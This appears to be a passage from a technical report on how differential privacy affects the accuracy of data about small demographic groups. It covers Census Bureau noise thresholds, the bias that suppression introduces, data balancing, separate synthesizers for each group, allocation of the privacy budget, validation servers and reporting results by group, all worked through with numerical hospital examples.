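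The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods for the Detailed Demographic and Housing Characteristics File A* (2023) gives an example with 5,350 Singaporeans. Their noisy total is 5,355, which qualifies them for nine age categories. The algorithm then adds noise to 18 counts, nine for each sex, and the published total is their sum, 5,372.

The Bureau set the noise to meet accuracy targets. For detailed groups, 95 percent of individual national and state counts should be within three people of the true count, and 95 percent of those for smaller areas (counties, towns, tracts and tribal lands) should be within 11. For broad regional groups, such as Europeans or Polynesians, the margin is 50. A sum of several counts has a wider margin because it contains the noise in all of them. The table shows the thresholds and margins for detailed groups.

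| Table published | Group's size in the nation or a state | Margin for the total | Group's size in a smaller area | Margin for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0–499 | ±3 | 22–999 | ±11 |
| 4 age categories | 500–999 | ±8.5 | 1,000–4,999 | ±31 |
| 9 age categories | 1,000–6,999 | ±13 | 5,000–19,999 | ±47 |
| 23 age categories | 7,000 or more | ±20 | 20,000 or more | ±75 |

Withholding detail keeps the smallest groups' totals accurate. If a national group of 400 got the table with 23 age categories, its 46 counts would average fewer than nine people, and the margin for its total would be 20 instead of 3. But the published table doesn't show how many of the 400 are children.

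In smaller areas, the Bureau suppressed totals below 22, because noise would otherwise make a group appear where none of its members live. A tract with no members of a group still has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a noisy total of 22 or more. With more than 80,000 tracts, each group will appear by chance in about four such tracts.

Suppression also biases the small counts that remain, as Haney and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a group has 20 members in each of 100 tracts, and a tract's count is published only if it is 22 or more after noise is added. About 40 tracts meet that threshold. Their published counts average about 25, above the true 20, but add up to only about 1,000 people, half the group's true total.

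The Census Bureau suppressed 95.5 percent of county totals for detailed groups, nearly all in counties where the group had no members, according to its *Data Quality for Detailed Race and Ethnicity Groups* (2023). Those empty counties make the high suppression rate less of a concern, but the rate does not measure what share of each group's members live in places with suppressed counts.

In 2010, the Census Bureau used a single threshold of 100 for every table and area. Advancing Justice – AAJC (2024) called the new thresholds an improvement but noted that the method has limitations. The June 2026 ban on noise rules out SafeTab-P for the 2030 census. The Bureau could still give smaller groups less detailed tables, since that is coarsening rather than noise, but exact counts for groups of a few dozen people would be much harder to protect.

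### Balancing the data before synthesis

In *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that three of four synthesizers often made classifiers less fair. To test a remedy, they divided the real records into four categories by group and outcome, for example men and women with high and low incomes. They randomly discarded records from the three larger categories until all four were the same size, and trained the synthesizer on the remaining records.

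The team used COMPAS, Adult and newer income records from the American Community Survey. For each synthesizer and dataset, they made 80 synthetic datasets with balancing and 80 without, at ε from 1 to 8. On the newer income data, the three synthesizers nearly doubled the average gap between men's and women's error rates. Balancing reduced the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. MST, the fourth synthesizer, kept the groups' shares almost unchanged and did not need balancing. Results varied more between runs at the same ε than between different values of ε.

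Balancing can throw away most of the data. If 20 percent of the hospital's 400 minority patients returned within thirty days, the smallest category would have 80 patients. Cutting all four categories to that size would leave 320 of the hospital's 10,000 patients. Half of the synthetic patients would belong to the minority and half would return, so the table would be useless for planning beds. A model trained on it would also overestimate most patients' risk unless the developer corrected for the true rates.

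It also weakens the privacy guarantee, and the paper does not account for this. If one of those 80 patients were missing from the data, the program would keep only 79 in each category, so one person's presence can change four records. A synthesizer run at ε = 1 then guarantees only ε = 4 by the usual rule for changes to several records. The hospital could reduce this problem by using a noisy count to set how many records it keeps.

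### Separate estimates for each group

Fitting a separate synthesizer to each group avoids discarding data, and it worked well in Andrey and colleagues' experiments when privacy was weak. In *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact*, Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco (2024) examined how much this approach worsens results for larger groups. Their method runs every group's synthesizer at the full ε, then draws records from each in proportion to the group's size, as given by public data.

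Calculating separate means for the minority and majority can leave the overall mean almost as accurate. Suppose the hospital publishes its patients' mean age at ε = 1, with ages limited to between 0 and 100. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 · 100/10,000 = 0.014 years for all patients together and √2 · 100/400 = 0.35 years for the minority alone. To calculate the overall mean from the separate ones, the hospital multiplies the minority's mean by 0.04, its share of patients, which reduces its noise to 0.014 years. The majority's mean contributes the same amount, so the combined noise is 0.02 years, compared with 0.014 when the hospital calculates the overall mean directly. The minority's own mean is typically within a few months of the truth.

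Estimating the mean separately for each of k groups increases the noise in the overall mean by a factor of about √k, so nine groups roughly triple it. But in tests on New York census records, Rosenblatt and colleagues found that separate estimates sometimes improved the overall mean, because people within a group were more alike than people in the population as a whole. The method worked poorly for income, which has a very wide range.

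The paper also tested MST, AIM and a third synthesizer, GEM, at ε from 0.01 to 5. At ε of 1 or more, using separate models lowered accuracy in predicting employment by at most about 2 percent. With GEM, using separate models greatly reduced errors in the groups' averages. The paper reports a reduction of at least 200 percent, but an error can't fall by more than 100 percent, so this probably means that errors were at least three times as large without separate models.

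For AIM, the effect of separate models depends on the measure. They improved groups' averages at larger privacy budgets but not at small ones. They improved tables of three attributes at ε below 1 but sometimes made them worse at larger values. An organization should therefore test the method on the patterns its users need.

The method also needs a group label for every person and reliable group sizes, which Rosenblatt and colleagues concede may not exist for a particular hospital. If the minority makes up 6 percent of the town but only 4 percent of the patients, a hospital using the town's figures would generate 600 minority patients instead of 400.

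### A larger budget for a smaller group

The most direct remedy is to give a small group a larger ε. For a count of the hospital's 400 minority patients to have the same relative error as a count of the other 9,600, the minority would need an ε 24 times as large. Even doubling ε weakens the protection noticeably. If an attacker starts out thinking that a patient is equally likely to be in the data or not, the release can raise the attacker's confidence to at most

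e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This is 73 percent at ε = 1, 88 percent at ε = 2 and practically 100 percent at ε = 24.

The hospital could instead keep the same ε for everyone and allocate more of it to tables relevant to the minority, as the Census Bureau did for tribal areas in 2020.

Suppose the hospital has a total privacy budget of 1 for ten tables. It could give 0.28 to the table of ethnic group by diabetes and 0.08 to each of the others, instead of 0.1 to each table. The typical error in the number of minority patients with diabetes would fall from 14 to 5, while typical errors in the other nine tables would rise from 14 to 18. That rise would matter little for the majority's counts, but it would make the minority's counts in those nine tables less accurate. The hospital would therefore have to know which table the minority needs most.

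### Rerunning an analysis on the real data

A validation server lets researchers develop an analysis on synthetic data and then have it rerun on the real records. Census Bureau staff offered this service to users of the SIPP Synthetic Beta. The Urban Institute, a research organization, has worked with the US Internal Revenue Service on an automated version for tax records that would add noise to the results.

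Rerunning an analysis on the real data would reveal errors such as the SIPP file's low estimate of the return to schooling. But researchers are more likely to request this check when they have found something. A researcher who saw no disadvantage for a minority group in the synthetic file might not request it, even though synthesis can hide a real disadvantage. Researchers can avoid this by deciding which groups to examine before they see the synthetic results.

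The answers also need protection. If the server gave exact counts, someone could ask how many minority patients have diabetes, then how many of those are under 93. If only one minority patient is 93 or older, subtracting the second count from the first would reveal whether that person has diabetes. Adding noise to the answers prevents this, but each answer uses some of the privacy budget. Fifty questions at ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 5, and each count would typically be off by 14 people.

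The 2026 order still allows synthetic files for testing code, so the Bureau could combine them with secure access to real records. Jarosz and colleagues expect researchers to depend more on secure data centres as public files lose detail. The Bureau plans to expand their capacity, but users worry about access costs and about bottlenecks for smaller institutions.

To check a trained model, the hospital could run the developer's whole training program on its real records and report only each group's accuracy, with noise added. The developer would learn roughly how much accuracy the minority group had lost, without receiving a model that might have memorized patients' records.

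### Publishing the noisy measurements

An agency can also publish its noisy counts from before post-processing, as the Census Bureau eventually did. Kaul and Mukherjee (2024) recount the dispute in *Equitable differential privacy*. Privacy experts and data users objected that post-processing could introduce biases that were hard to correct. In October 2022, a data user sued for the noisy counts under the Freedom of Information Act. The Bureau refused in December but released the first file the following April. Abowd later explained that the original files had mixed noisy counts with confidential information, and that the Bureau needed new software to separate them. Kaul and Mukherjee argue that the Bureau might have avoided the lawsuit by explaining this sooner.

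The noisy counts are useful because their errors average out to zero. In the earlier example of a group with 200 members in a town of 100 blocks, the noisy block counts add up to 200, give or take about 28, as long as the agency does not alter the negative ones.

Analysts can also correct relationships if they know how much noise the agency added. Suppose a researcher fits a line to predict each block's clinic visits from its noisy count of group members. Noise makes the slope too shallow by the factor

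variance of true counts / (variance of true counts + variance of noise) = 36 / (36 + 8) = 0.82

The researcher can calculate the variance of the noisy counts, 44, and the agency can publish the variance of the noise, 8. Dividing the slope by (44 − 8)/44, or about 0.82, removes the bias on average.

Publishing these counts does not weaken the formal guarantee, which already covers them. But negative counts of people confuse readers, and most training software needs complete records, so an agency would usually have to publish synthetic records as well.

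A hospital that uses MST or AIM could publish its noisy marginals alongside the synthetic table. Even a list of the marginals it measured would help. If the list omits ethnic group by return, users will know not to rely on the synthetic records for that relationship.

### Consulting the groups concerned

Kaul and Mukherjee define equitable differential privacy as designing, communicating and implementing private algorithms in ways that "ensure equitable outcomes". Their paper is a case study of how the Census Bureau dealt with users of its data between 2016 and 2024, and does not propose an algorithm.

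In 2018 the Bureau asked the public which tables they needed, but explained confidentiality only in general terms, which caused concern and confusion. It later released demonstration files, held public workshops and published summaries of the feedback. Kaul and Mukherjee consider the demonstration files especially valuable because they gave researchers, officials and advocacy groups the same data to test and argue about.

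This account of why the 2020 data improved is plausible, but the paper did not measure whether the changes made the data fairer. It also relies on published documents, which contain more information about organizations that could attend workshops than about the communities they represent. Participants at the 2022 workshop urged the Bureau to speak to local communities.

A decade of discussions with tribal leaders led the Census Bureau to report tribes individually instead of combining them into larger groupings. This makes each count smaller and its noise relatively larger. Tribal leaders may reasonably prefer a noisier count of their own tribe to an accurate figure that combines several. Consultation also led the Bureau to count Sikhs separately from Asian Indians.

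The Census Bureau made its household tables for detailed groups more accurate by raising the confidence level from 90 to 95 percent in response to comments on a trial version, according to its *New Data, Guidance on 2020 Census Household Data*.

Members of a group may disagree. A tribal government that needs accurate figures for funding might accept a larger ε, while a member who lives far from other members would bear more of the risk. Kaul and Mukherjee cite a proposal by the statisticians Claire Bowen and Joshua Snoke that groups should be able to reach equally satisfactory combinations of privacy and usefulness. The proposal allows for different preferences between groups but not disagreement within one.

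### What carries over to text

Texts used to train language models usually come without a list of the groups represented in them or reliable totals for each group. A company may know which account sent a message but not the writer's ethnicity or dialect. Guessing these with a classifier would introduce errors and create new sensitive information about users.

Hospital notes often have labels, so a developer could use a version of SafeTab-P's adaptive step on them. The developer would take a noisy count of each group's notes and use detailed control codes only for groups with enough notes. A group with 5,000 notes might have codes for many diagnoses, while a group with 100 might have only a code for the group itself.

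Balancing works less well for text. Balancing the collection with 100 dialect texts among 10,000 would leave only 200 texts, fewer than one batch in the earlier DP-SGD example. The developer could instead repeat each dialect text ten times, but this would make the privacy guarantee for those texts up to ten times weaker. A separate generator for the dialect would have only 100 texts to learn from, probably too few for private training.

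Publishing noisy measurements is useful for some text methods. A company that uses Aug-PE could publish the noisy vote totals with the candidate texts, so readers could see whether candidates in the dialect received many votes. Readers could learn almost nothing from the noisy gradients of DP-SGD, however.

Testing on real texts and consulting the writers carry over best, because neither requires a complete list of groups. A company could recruit speakers of a dialect, keep their texts out of the generator's training data, and test the finished model on them. It could also show these speakers the private synthetic texts, with no further loss of privacy, and ask whether the texts sound like their own writing. Both methods would still miss any dialect the company did not think of.

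### A minimum report by group

Organizations that release private synthetic data could publish a short report on each group. The table lists suggested minimum contents, with figures from the hospital examples.

| Item | Example for minority patients |
|---|---|
| People in the real and synthetic data | 400 and 250 |
| Relationships that the synthesizer measured for this group | Diabetes, but not return within thirty days |
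| Largest known error in the group's patterns | 12% return, instead of 20% |
| Model accuracy on real test patients after training on real data, synthetic data without privacy noise, and the released data | 76%, 71% and 68% |
| Number of test patients and margin of error | 50 patients, ±13 points |
| ε, what it protects, and whether it is the same for every group | ε = 1 for each patient's whole record, the same for every group |

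For text data, the report should also include the share of the group's real texts that have a similar synthetic text, and what members of the group thought of the synthetic texts.

The hospital would have to protect the report as well, since most of its figures come from real patients. It should set aside part of the privacy budget for the report before it generates the data, and give a margin of error that includes the added noise. The margin in the table accounts only for random variation in which patients were chosen for the test set.

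The hospital should publish its result for the group, even if the margin of error makes it inconclusive, rather than merge the group with others, because other hospitals could add their results to it. If ten hospitals tested the same model on 50 minority patients each, the combined margin would be about four points. Adding noise at ε = 1 to each hospital's number of correct predictions would widen that margin by less than half a point. The hospitals would first have to agree on who belongs to the group.
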